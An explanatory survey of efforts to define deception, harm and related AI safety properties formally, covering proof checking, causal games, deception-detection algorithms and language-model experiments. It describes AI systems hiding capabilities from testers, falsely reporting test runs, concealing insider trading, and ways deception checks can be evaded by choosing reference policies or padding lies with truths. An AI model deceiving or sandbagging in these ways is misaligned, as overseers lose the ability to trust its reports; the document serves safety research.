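# Formal definitions of deception, harm, corrigibility and power-seeking as AI safety specifications

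## What a safety proof needs from a definition

AI safety researchers get most of their evidence from testing, in which they give a system many inputs and look for bad behaviour. Some want stronger evidence, a mathematical proof that a system has a given safety property, and such a proof needs a mathematical statement of the property. Over the past decade or so, computer scientists and philosophers have therefore tried to define four ideas that recur in discussions of dangerous AI: deception, harm, corrigibility (an AI's readiness to let people correct, change or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them) and power-seeking (a tendency to gain resources, influence or options beyond what a task calls for).

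### Specifications and machine-checked proofs

A specification is a formal statement of the property that a system should have. The specification for a program that sorts numbers requires that the output contain exactly the numbers in the input, and that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. Without the first requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification.

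A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a small trusted program verifies every step. Lean is a widely used language for such proofs, and its trusted program is called the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains why Lean's developers advise users not to rely on the kernel alone. In 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs, and discoveries of bugs in the kernel and other Lean checkers spiked. The developers responded with additional independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

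AI systems can now write arguments that are too long or too hard for people to follow. If a system writes its argument in Lean, a checker can examine every step, and people need to read only the statement being proved, which may take one line even when the proof takes hundreds of pages. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) presents this as a form of scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Miranda also warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement leaves people worse off than no proof.

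### A settled statement and an unsettled one

In November 2026 this division of labour worked on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The conjecture is that every zero of the function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, places the whole claim in two of the 175,187 files.

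The Lean community certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, lists the four things the community's members checked: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement (which two independent tools confirmed), and several independent checkers accept the proof. None of these checks required understanding the argument. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical prose, and its draft of 22 November still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. A proof of about 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November with theorem statements identical to the originals, so readers who had already checked the statements had no new ones to read.

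All this depended on agreement about the words. Mathematicians all use "zeta function" and "real part" in the same sense, and experts had vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

A formal statement can be wrong even when its terms have settled meanings. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

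A theorem's statement can also be long once its definitions are counted. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them.

The slip with Fermat's Last Theorem made the statement too strong. People tend to notice that kind of error because nobody can prove a false statement. An error that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous because every checker accepts the proof, but the result covers less than its readers believe. The sorting program that returns an empty list is an example.

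The statement "this system never deceives anyone" is as short as the Riemann hypothesis, but its terms have no agreed formal meaning. People disagree about whether a bluff in poker is deception, and about whether silence can deceive when it leaves someone's mistake uncorrected. If deception requires an intention, someone has to explain what it means for a neural network to intend something. A careful reader of a Lean file could confirm that the code matches a definition in a published paper, but no proof checker can determine whether that definition matches deception.

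*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a general scheme for using such statements, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee therefore depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37%. The paper treats specification as routine for narrow properties, such as a robot avoiding collisions, and as much harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because people disagree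 about borderline cases of harm.

### Cause, intervention and counterfactual

Most of the definitions of deception and harm use the mathematics of cause and effect, which a small medical example can introduce. Let X be 1 if a patient receives a drug and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. In a large trial, a coin flip decides who receives the drug. The recovery rate is 80% among treated patients and 50% among untreated patients.

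A structural causal model consists of variables, equations saying how each is fixed by its causes, and a probability distribution over the unexplained inputs. Here the inputs are the coin and the patient's constitution. The equation for X copies the coin. The equation for Y takes the drug and the constitution together and returns recovery or illness. Since both X and Y have only two values, there are only four kinds of constitution that matter, and the distribution gives the share of patients with each. Two such models, A and B, fit the trial equally well:

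| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without the drug | 50% | 30% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 30% | 50% |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 20% |
| Stays ill either way | 20% | 0% |
| Recovery rate with the drug | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery rate without the drug | 50% | 50% |

An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. In both models, setting X to 1 for everybody gives a recovery rate of 80%, and setting it to 0 gives 50%. Observing who took the drug is different, because if doctors gave it mainly to strong patients, the recovery rate among the treated would reflect their strength as well as the drug. Setting X removes the link between strength and treatment, and randomised trials work because assigning the drug by coin toss also removes it.

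A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in this very case had one thing been different, such as whether a patient who received the drug and stayed ill would have recovered without it. To work this out, we use what happened to narrow down the patient's constitution, then set X to 0 and calculate Y with the constitution unchanged. In model A, the only treated patients who stay ill are those who stay ill either way, so the patient would certainly not have recovered. In model B, the only such patients are those who recover only without the drug, so the patient certainly would have recovered. By one natural reading of "harm", the drug harmed nobody in model A and a fifth of the treated patients in model B.

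No trial of any size can show which model is right, because the same patient can't both receive the drug and go without it. But a trial can narrow the range, and Tian and Pearl (2013) derive the exact limits in *Probabilities of Causation*. If p is the recovery rate with the drug and q is the rate without it, the share of patients who recover only with the drug is at least p − q (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. In the example this gives 30% to 50%, with models A and B at the two ends.

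The gap can matter in court, where a judge may ask whether the drug was, more probably than not, the reason a treated patient recovered. The probability that it was is 30/80 (37.5%) in model A and 50/80 (62.5%) in model B.

If we assume that the drug never prevents a recovery, a condition Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, then model B is ruled out and the share is exactly 30%. Data can sometimes refute this assumption but cannot establish it. More generally, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that no assumption strong enough to yield arbitrary counterfactuals from observations and experiments can be verified statistically, even with every possible experiment. Experiments do determine the counterfactuals in a system with no randomness, but for most questions about people, a counterfactual verdict rests partly on assumption.

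### Decisions, payoffs and time

Deception and power-seeking involve agents that make choices, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends structural causal models to include such agents. In a causal game, some variables are agents' decisions and some are their payoffs. A decision has no equation until the agent picks a policy, which is a rule for acting on the information available. Once every agent has a policy, the game becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and the calculations above apply.

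The medical example becomes a causal game if an AI prescriber decides X and receives a payoff of 1 when the patient recovers. Treating has an expected payoff of 0.8 and withholding has 0.5, so the best policy is to treat. Now suppose the supplier swaps the drug for one that cuts recovery to 20%. If the swap happens before the prescriber chooses a policy, and the prescriber learns of it, the best policy is to withhold, and half the patients recover. If it happens afterwards, the prescriber keeps treating and 20% recover.

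*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) uses this difference to define agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. By this test, a trained network whose parameters no longer change is generally not an agent, but the network together with its training process is. Anyone who wants to attribute an intention to an AI system must therefore decide which of the two to examine.

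Definitions of power-seeking usually need to cover a longer stretch of time, and many use a Markov decision process. This model has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the patient is either ill or well. An ill patient recovers with probability 0.8 on each day of treatment and 0.5 on each day of waiting, and a patient who recovers stays well. Each day in the well state earns a reward of 1. A discount factor of 0.9 makes each day's reward count 10% less than the previous day's.

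The value of a state under a policy is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state on. The value of being well is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If V is the value of being ill under daily treatment, then V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), so V is about 8.8. The same calculation for a policy of waiting gives about 8.2. Models A and B produce the same Markov decision process for the patient's first day, because it contains the chances of recovery but not what would have happened to a given patient otherwise. A definition written only in terms of the decision process therefore avoids untestable counterfactuals, but it also can't express them.

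### Four questions for any definition

In clear cases, a definition should give the answer people already agree on. Suppose someone defines harm as leaving a patient worse off than before. By this definition, a doctor who gives a dying patient the best possible care, and slows the decline without stopping it, has done harm. A doctor whose needless drug turns a full recovery into a partial one has done no harm, because the patient still ends up better off than before. Both verdicts are wrong, and a proof that a system never causes "harm" in this sense would inherit both mistakes. Borderline cases are weaker evidence against a definition, because the ordinary concept is unclear there too.

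Many definitions also require an input that they do not supply. Suppose the prescriber gives the drug with an 80% recovery rate when one with a 90% rate is available. The patient's prospects are better than with no treatment but worse than with the other drug. Whether the prescriber harmed the patient depends on the default, the action or level of welfare against which harm is measured, and the formula does not determine the default. So it is necessary to ask what inputs a definition needs and who chooses them, because a developer who is free to pick the default may be able to pick one that lets the system pass.

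Another question is whether an optimiser can satisfy the definition without serving its purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. A measure of harm may be accurate while nobody is trying to score well on it, but become inaccurate once a capable system searches for ways to satisfy it. If the specification requires that at least half of the prescriber's patients recover, the prescriber can meet it by turning away the sickest. A more powerful system will find more of these gaps, so its specification has to be more accurate.

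Whether anyone can check the definition on a real system also matters. A definition that refers to what an AI believes is hard to apply to a neural network without a reliable way of reading beliefs from it. A definition that uses counterfactuals about people runs into the limits that Tian and Pearl describe. Counterfactuals about the AI's own behaviour are easier to check, because engineers can often rerun a program with the same random inputs and one thing changed, which they cannot do with a person.

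## Deception as intentionally causing a false belief: the causal-game definition

Many philosophers hold that one person deceives another by intentionally giving them a false belief that the deceiver does not share. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt turned this idea into a definition for causal games. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it in three clauses. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

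- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes φ, and φ is false;
- S does not believe φ.

S might be an AI system and T a person who reads its reports. A proposition is any statement about the values of the game's variables, such as "S is strong" or "the tests ran and none failed".

### Belief and intention as patterns of behaviour

The definition uses "belief" and "intention" to describe patterns in what an agent does and would do in other circumstances, so it does not depend on whether machines can have beliefs or intentions in some further sense, which people dispute.

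An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. A man who takes an umbrella believes that it will rain if he would also have taken it after seeing the rain start, and would have left it at home after seeing a clear sky. If he carries the umbrella whatever the weather, his behaviour reveals no belief about rain. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) note in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that, under this definition, an agent cannot believe both φ and its negation, and has no false beliefs about anything it directly observes.

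The test of intention compares the agent's actual policy with a reference policy, an alternative way of behaving. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed, the reference policy would serve the agent at least as well as its actual policy. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

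In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ the reference policy and U the agent's payoff. The agent intends to cause the outcome of a variable O if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with O fixed at the value π would give it],

and if the inequality fails when O is left alone. The last condition excludes cases in which the reference policy was at least as good to begin with.

### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to a small game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. S observes its own type, but T does not. S then defends or retreats, and T sees which before deciding whether to attack. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. S earns 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. S's payoffs are:

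| | T attacks | T does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| S is strong and defends | 1 | 3 |
| S is strong and retreats | 0 | 2 |
| S is weak and defends | 0 | 2 |
| S is weak and retreats | 1 | 3 |

Suppose T attacks if and only if S retreats. A strong S does best to defend. A weak S also defends, because it gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. S is strong nine times in ten when it defends, so T gets 0.9 on average by not attacking and 0.1 by attacking. Neither can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. S gets 2.9 on average, compared with 2.8 under the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak.

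Suppose S is weak, and let φ be "S is strong". T does not attack. It would have done the same if it had seen that S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. So T believes φ, and φ is false.

To test S's intention, we compare its policy with the honest one. If T were certain not to attack, S would get 3 from the honest policy whatever its type, more than the 2.9 it gets from its own policy. S would then have no reason to defend when weak, so it intends to prevent the attack.

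S also does not believe that it is strong. It defends whichever type it observes, so its behaviour reveals no belief about its type at all. (At this point the paper has "weak" where the definition calls for "strong". By the same test S does not believe that it is weak either, although it has just observed that it is.)

All three clauses hold in the one game in ten in which S is weak, so S deceives T. In the other nine, S acts the same way, but T's belief is true, so S does not deceive T.

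T knows that one defender in ten is weak, but still counts as falsely believing that this one is strong, because the definition treats belief as all-or-nothing. By the same reasoning, a successful bluff in poker is deception, since the opponent folds as they would have against a strong hand.

### Checking every setting

Sahbane and colleagues turn the definition into an algorithm. It takes a game, a policy for each player, a reference policy and a proposition φ. The algorithm checks each combination of values for the game's chance variables, and it stops and reports deception at the first one where S intends to cause T's decision, T believes φ, S does not believe φ, and φ is false. If it finds none, it reports that the policy is not deceptive.

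The war game has only two settings. When S is strong, φ is true and the algorithm moves on. When S is weak, the algorithm reports deception.

The algorithm tries every setting, so its answer is always correct for the game, reference policy and proposition it receives. But the number of settings doubles with each additional yes/no variable. Twenty variables give about a million settings, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For larger games, Sahbane and colleagues suggest sampling settings at random, which gives statistical evidence but not a proof. If a policy deceived in one setting in a million, a sample of 1,000 would miss the deception 99.9% of the time.

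Testing for intention can also take a lot of computation, because an agent may act for several reasons at once and a test has to search through combinations of them. The idea behind the test comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). They conjecture that deciding intention is in general as hard as the hardest problems in a complexity class that computer scientists believe is larger than NP. The computation stays manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent, which they expect to be common in practice.

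Each run of the check also covers only one proposition, so someone has to choose which propositions to check. Five yes/no variables have 32 possible combinations of values, and more than four billion distinct propositions can be made about them, one for each set of combinations in which a proposition could be true.

### Training a signaller not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues compare two ways of preventing deception during training. One uses path-specific objectives. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) developed this method for parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent learns to maximise only the effects on its payoff that do not pass through such a part. In the war game, this means deleting the causal arrow from S's decision to T's decision and letting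 T's decision follow a fixed distribution during training. S's action then affects its payoff only through the 1 it earns for choosing the action that suits its type, so S learns the honest policy.

Ward and colleagues later proved that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its payoff. This helps explain why the approach works, since without the arrow S cannot intentionally cause T's decision in the training game.

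The other method is shielding. Training starts from a policy known to be safe. The trainer repeatedly computes a better policy, runs the deception check on it with the current policy as the reference, and adopts it only if it passes.

The two methods come apart in a second game. S sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and also sees whether a bonus is available, which happens a tenth of the time. S reports a number, and T, who sees only the report, bets on the true one. S earns something when T bets correctly. When the bonus is available, S earns more if T bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). T does best to trust the report, since it is right at least nine times in ten. The results were:

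| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive, highest payoff | Deceptive, highest payoff |
| Path-specific objectives | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, but S learns nothing |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

In the betting game, S can earn a payoff only by influencing T. Removing that path removes both honest and dishonest influence, so every policy becomes equally good for S. An AI system trained this way would have no incentive to deceive its users, but it would also have no incentive to teach or advise them.

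The betting game also shows why the choice of proposition matters. Suppose S cheats only when the true number is 2, by reporting 0. This policy would pass a check for deception about the proposition "the number is 1", because T believes that proposition only when it is true.

Sahbane and colleagues present their experiments as a proof of concept. Both games last one step, T's policy is fixed, and the best policies are simple enough to find by hand.

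Farquhar and colleagues also warn that path-specific objectives remove the incentive to influence the protected part of the world, but the influence can remain as a side effect. Suppose S in the war game earns the extra 1 for defending whatever its type. An S trained without the arrow will always defend, and T will still mistake every weak S for a strong one. But S does not defend in order to prevent the attack, because even if T were certain not to attack, always defending would earn 3 on average and the honest policy 2.9. The definition therefore does not count this as deception, though T is wrong as often as before.

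Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the protected part to be stable, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm, and say that proving stability is an open problem. They also show that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot determine these path-specific effects, so the trainer needs a causal model.

### Cases that separate the definition from the ordinary concept

Under this definition, a target has no belief about a claim if it would act the same whether it learned that the claim was true or false, so nobody can deceive it about that claim. Suppose an AI system falsely tells an engineer that it ran the tests on some software, and the engineer would have released the software regardless. Most people would call this deception, but it does not meet the definition, so a proof that the system never deceives this engineer could be vacuous.

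One reply is that the model leaves out some of the engineer's decisions. If a colleague later asks whether the tests passed, the engineer's answer will depend on what the system reported, and a model that includes this decision gives the expected result. But the result then depends on which decisions the modeller includes, and a proof would cover only those decisions.

The definition also requires the attempt to deceive to succeed. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes a human who is testing whether an AI system reports its capabilities truthfully. The human can see the capabilities directly and will deploy only a truthful system. The AI system mistakenly believes that it is being tested for dangerous capabilities, and that the human sees only what it chooses to show and will deploy only a weak system. So when its capabilities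 are high, it hides them. The human is not fooled and does not deploy it, so the definition does not count this as deception.

A failed attempt to deceive does not count as deception, because the human has no false belief. This matches ordinary usage, but an overseer would still want to know about the attempt. A system that tried to deceive at every opportunity would satisfy the specification as long as its overseers saw through it. Causal games normally assume that all players share a correct picture of the game. Foxabbott and colleagues drop this assumption so that each player can have its own picture.

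The formal definition also covers cases that the philosophers' definition excludes, because it requires S to cause T's decision but not T's false belief. Suppose a customer has got the idea from a newspaper that a car is electric, and would not buy it otherwise. The dealer knows that it runs on petrol, and intentionally causes the purchase by offering an honest discount. The customer's belief is false and the dealer does not share it, so all three clauses of the formal definition hold. Some people will accept that this is deception, because the dealer profits from a mistake that one sentence could correct. Others will say that the dealer's silence falls short of deception.

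The clause about S's own belief causes a different problem. In the war game, the standard example, S satisfies it by ignoring its type. Starace and colleagues adapt the definition to algorithms and paraphrase this clause as requiring that the algorithm's behaviour "would differ if φ were actually true". A weak S that always defends would also defend if it were strong, so it does not deceive T by this wording, although it does under the original definition.

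Suppose S learns its type from an instrument that sometimes shows a weak S as strong. In one such game, S is weak, the instrument reads "strong", and S defends. A person in this position would be making an honest mistake. But S would have defended after either reading, so by the behavioural test it does not believe that it is strong, and the clause about its own belief does not exempt it from counting as deceptive.

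Under the 2024 theory of intention, however, S does not intentionally cause T's decision in this game. Ward and colleagues consider the settings in which an outcome gives the agent a reason to act. Under the honest policy, which follows the instrument, S would also have defended in this game, and T would still have held back. S's reason for always defending comes only from the games in which the instrument reads "weak", so S intentionally causes T's decision only in those games.

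### The choice of reference policy

Suppose we replace the honest reference policy used so far in the war game with the policy of always retreating. If T were certain not to attack, always retreating would earn S 2 when strong and 3 when weak, or 2.1 on average. That is less than the 2.9 S earns by always defending, so S would still defend. By this comparison, S does not intend to prevent the attack and so does not deceive T, even though S's behaviour and T's mistake are the same as before.

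This is a problem for shielding, because the definition counts always retreating as non-deceptive: T attacks a retreating S, and S prefers not to be attacked. A developer could declare this policy safe and start training from it, and the check would then approve always defending, the policy the shield is meant to block.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduced, and defend, the freedom to choose what an action is compared with. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, turning down one that pays the same and would please his parents. Compared with taking no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. Both descriptions seem right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with doing nothing, with what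 people expect, or with what society regards as the moral choice, and they accept that people may disagree about which comparison is appropriate.

For deception, the honest policy is the obvious candidate. It is easy to write down in the war game, but much harder to define for a chatbot that has to choose what to mention in a summary.

What an agent intends also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that an agent can divert onto a loop, where it will hit a man and stop before reaching five others. The agent intends the man's death if the model uses a single variable for the hit and the death, but intends only the hit if the model uses a separate variable for each.

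Something similar happens in the war game with always retreating as the reference. Ward and colleagues allow an agent to intend several outcomes together, like a donor who gives to charity for several reasons, none sufficient alone. Suppose the model records S's payoff of 2 for avoiding attack and its payoff of 1 for the suitable action as separate variables. Guaranteeing both "no attack" and the payoff of 1 then makes always retreating as good as always defending, while guaranteeing only one of them does not. S therefore intends both, and it deceives T after all.

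Ward and colleagues also give a version of intention that requires neither a reference policy nor knowledge of the agent's payoffs. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when something else guarantees the outcome. In the war game, if we guarantee that T will not attack, S switches to the honest policy, so preventing the attack was S's reason for defending.

They prove that this version agrees with the one based on the agent's own beliefs and payoffs if the agent chooses a best policy under every possible change to the game and departs from the reference policy only for a strictly higher payoff. The proofs cover agents that make a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

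### Applying the test to language models

Few real systems meet those conditions exactly. A trained network with fixed parameters generally fails Kenton and colleagues' test of agency, so a developer may have to retrain it under each change to see what it intends. Ward and colleagues argue that a language model can adapt within a conversation, and tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, by changing its prompts.

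In one test, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The change suggests GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

In another test, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refused. Read literally, this strange result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4, since it changed its behaviour once the user already knew. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The added sentence may have revealed what the text was, in which case GPT-4 had not intended to teach anyone about explosives. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the explicit mention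 of C-4 led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. In a formal game we can fix one outcome without changing anything else, but telling a model in a prompt that an outcome is certain also gives it new information.

Still, tests of this kind have advantages over reading transcripts. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it will trade and deny it, and a method that uses only the transcript will classify this as deception. The causal-game definition does not, because the coins would fall the same way whatever outcome we guaranteed, and a system that never adapts has no intentions in this sense.

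Shkolnikov also tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading system that had acted on an insider tip and then had to say whether it had received one. In some versions of the prompt, the manager already knew about the tip, so a denial could not mislead her. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is evidence that the chance to mislead contributed to the models' choice.

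The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones. Shkolnikov adds that such results do not show where a deceptive aim came from, since the prompt or the training data may have supplied it. The causal-game definition ignores the origin of an aim, which seems right for a safety specification because the person misled is no better off if the aim came from a prompt.

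Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are more doubtful. They want to separate strategic deception, in which an agent acts because of the effect on someone's beliefs, from conditioned responses. A dog may whine at the door when it does not need to go out because whining has opened the door before. If the dog would stop whining if the door were open anyway, it fits the causal-game definition, which requires it to intend the owner's decision but not to have any notion of the owner's beliefs. This breadth is arguably an advantage in a specification for an AI system, but it means that "deceptive" covers behaviour much simpler than scheming.

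Smith and colleagues agree that telling the two apart requires putting a model in closely related scenarios and seeing how its behaviour changes. But they warn that a prompt meant only to reveal a model's beliefs can change them, and that a model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. They suggest that, in the worst case, there may be no settled fact about what a current language model believes or intends.

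Starace and colleagues defend the behavioural approach on practical grounds. An outsider can apply it by changing a system's inputs and watching its outputs, without settling whether the system has a mind. The approach also covers deception by means of true statements. They report on an AI game character built to mislead players simulated by language models. Of its successful deceptions, 95.8% relied on misdirection, such as selective framing, rather than falsehoods, so checking its statements for accuracy would have caught very few of them.

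Intention remains the weakest part of the definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes formally defining intention in AI as an open problem, and cites a standard textbook on multi-agent systems that called the attempt "the road to hell". Some researchers would rather do without intention, and *AI Deception* (2025) instead defines deception by its effect on the listener.

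## Deception as misleading effect, without intention

Biologists call some animals deceptive without asking what they intend. A stick insect looks like a twig, so predators overlook it, and the insect benefits from their mistake. *AI Deception* applies this idea to AI systems. This functional definition depends only on a message's effect on its receiver, whereas the causal-game definition depends on whether the signaller acted in order to bring about the target's decision.

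### The functional definition

A signaller sends a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief and then acts. The signal is deceptive if:

- the action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain;
- the action is a reasonable response for someone with that belief;
- the belief conflicts with what the signaller believes.

Suppose an AI sales assistant tells a customer that a laptop has a touchscreen, although its records show otherwise. The customer buys the laptop and the assistant's sales figures rise, so all three conditions hold. If the records wrongly list a touchscreen and the assistant repeats the error, the customer's belief is false but matches the assistant's, so this is not deception under the definition. That agrees with ordinary usage, but it means the definition depends on the signaller's beliefs even though it does not require intention.

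The definition also requires at least a potential gain, and *AI Deception* counts continued use and positive ratings as gains for a language model. This condition therefore rules out very little for a chatbot whose users act on its answers and come back.

These conditions alone also cover innocent misunderstandings. For example, an assistant may tell a customer that most buyers like a laptop's battery, and the customer may buy the laptop after concluding that the battery lasts all day, even though the assistant doesn't believe that it does. *AI Deception* therefore adds signs of a strategy: the signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender grows, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. By this standard, a model that impresses a user once with an invented citation has made an error, but it is deceiving if it invents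 more citations when they get higher ratings.

Testing whether a signaller's behaviour depends on its payoff is close to testing for intention, because both involve changing the payoff and checking whether the behaviour changes.

### Scoring how far a listener moves from the truth

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, leave out the speaker's beliefs and payoffs as well. They describe the world as a list of yes/no facts, written as 1s and 0s, and the listener's beliefs as a matching list. The distance between the lists is the sum of the differences, ignoring sign. Their score, belief misalignment, is

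(distance after the conversation − distance before it) ÷ number of utterances by the speaker.

Suppose a house is liable to flood, has no garage and has a garden, so the truth is (1, 0, 1). A buyer who knows nothing about it starts with a belief of 0.5 in each feature, a distance of 1.5 from the truth. The seller truthfully says that it has a garden but no garage, then falsely says that it never floods. The buyer believes all this and ends at (0, 0, 1), a distance of 1 from the truth.

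The score is (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25. A negative score means the listener ended up closer to the truth, so by this measure the seller did not deceive the buyer.

If the seller had told only the lie, the score would have been +0.5, but two truths about minor matters were enough to hide the lie. Nine pleasantries after the lie would also cut the score, from 0.5 to 0.05. Because only the first and last beliefs count, a seller who admits the flooding after the buyer has signed gets the same score as if the lie had never happened.

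Scoring each fact separately would reveal the lie, because the buyer's error about flooding rises by 0.5. Weighting the facts would also work if flooding counted more than twice as much as each of the others, but someone would have to choose the weights.

The score detects deception that contains no false statement. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the support agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer comes to believe it has one. A judge model checking for deceptive statements found none.

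The score also distinguishes misleading a listener from informing one. In another example, a buyer starts out wrong about two of five facts, and an honest seller corrects both, which gives a score of −0.67. An older measure adds up every change of belief in either direction, so it gives this seller 2 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 2.5.

### What the score found in language models

Abdulhai and colleagues generated conversations between pairs of language models. One model tried to persuade a buyer to view a house, a patient to live more healthily or a donor to give to charity, or bargained over a set of items. Another model read the dialogue and estimated the listener's beliefs. The gap between those beliefs and the truth is called belief misalignment. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deception, and their ratings correlated more closely with belief misalignment (0.79)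 than with any of the four other measures (0.58 to 0.74).

Eight models, now several generations old, averaged 0.41 with no instruction to deceive, on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1. This is an average score, not how often the models deceived. In the house task, scores generally ran from −1 to 0.5 before the adjustment. If the adjustment was linear, a model that left the buyer's beliefs unchanged would score about 0.67. The models' average of 0.42 in that task would then mean that buyers, on average, ended nearer the truth than they began.

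Abdulhai and colleagues also report that models deceive in about 26% of their turns. That figure matches the average of a different measure, in which a judge model decides whether each utterance is intended to deceive, so it depends on a judgement of intention.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and often uses human ratings, raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B in the house task from 0.37 to 0.49, and that of the larger 70B model from 0.20 to 0.67. In the nutrition task, it lowered the 8B model's score from 0.44 to 0.13 and the 70B model's from 0.52 to 0.33. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that tuned models deceive more when deception helps with the task.

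This reading is hard to reconcile with the house task, where the tuned 70B model scored 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the model may overcorrect. The score may also reflect something besides deception, such as how readily the simulated buyer believes what it is told.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to minimise the score. The score fell to 0.11, 77.6% below the instruction-tuned version's, while task success fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Because they used the same score for training and evaluation, the result does not show whether the model became more honest or learned to surround its lies with truths.

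### Honest error

A speaker who sincerely passes on a mistake gets the same belief-misalignment score as a liar. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, addresses this with a rule that counts a statement as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, the agent's actions or their outcome. Statements are judged against a log of what happened. An agent that falsely reports running tests would count as deceptive, even if the user would have released the software anyway.

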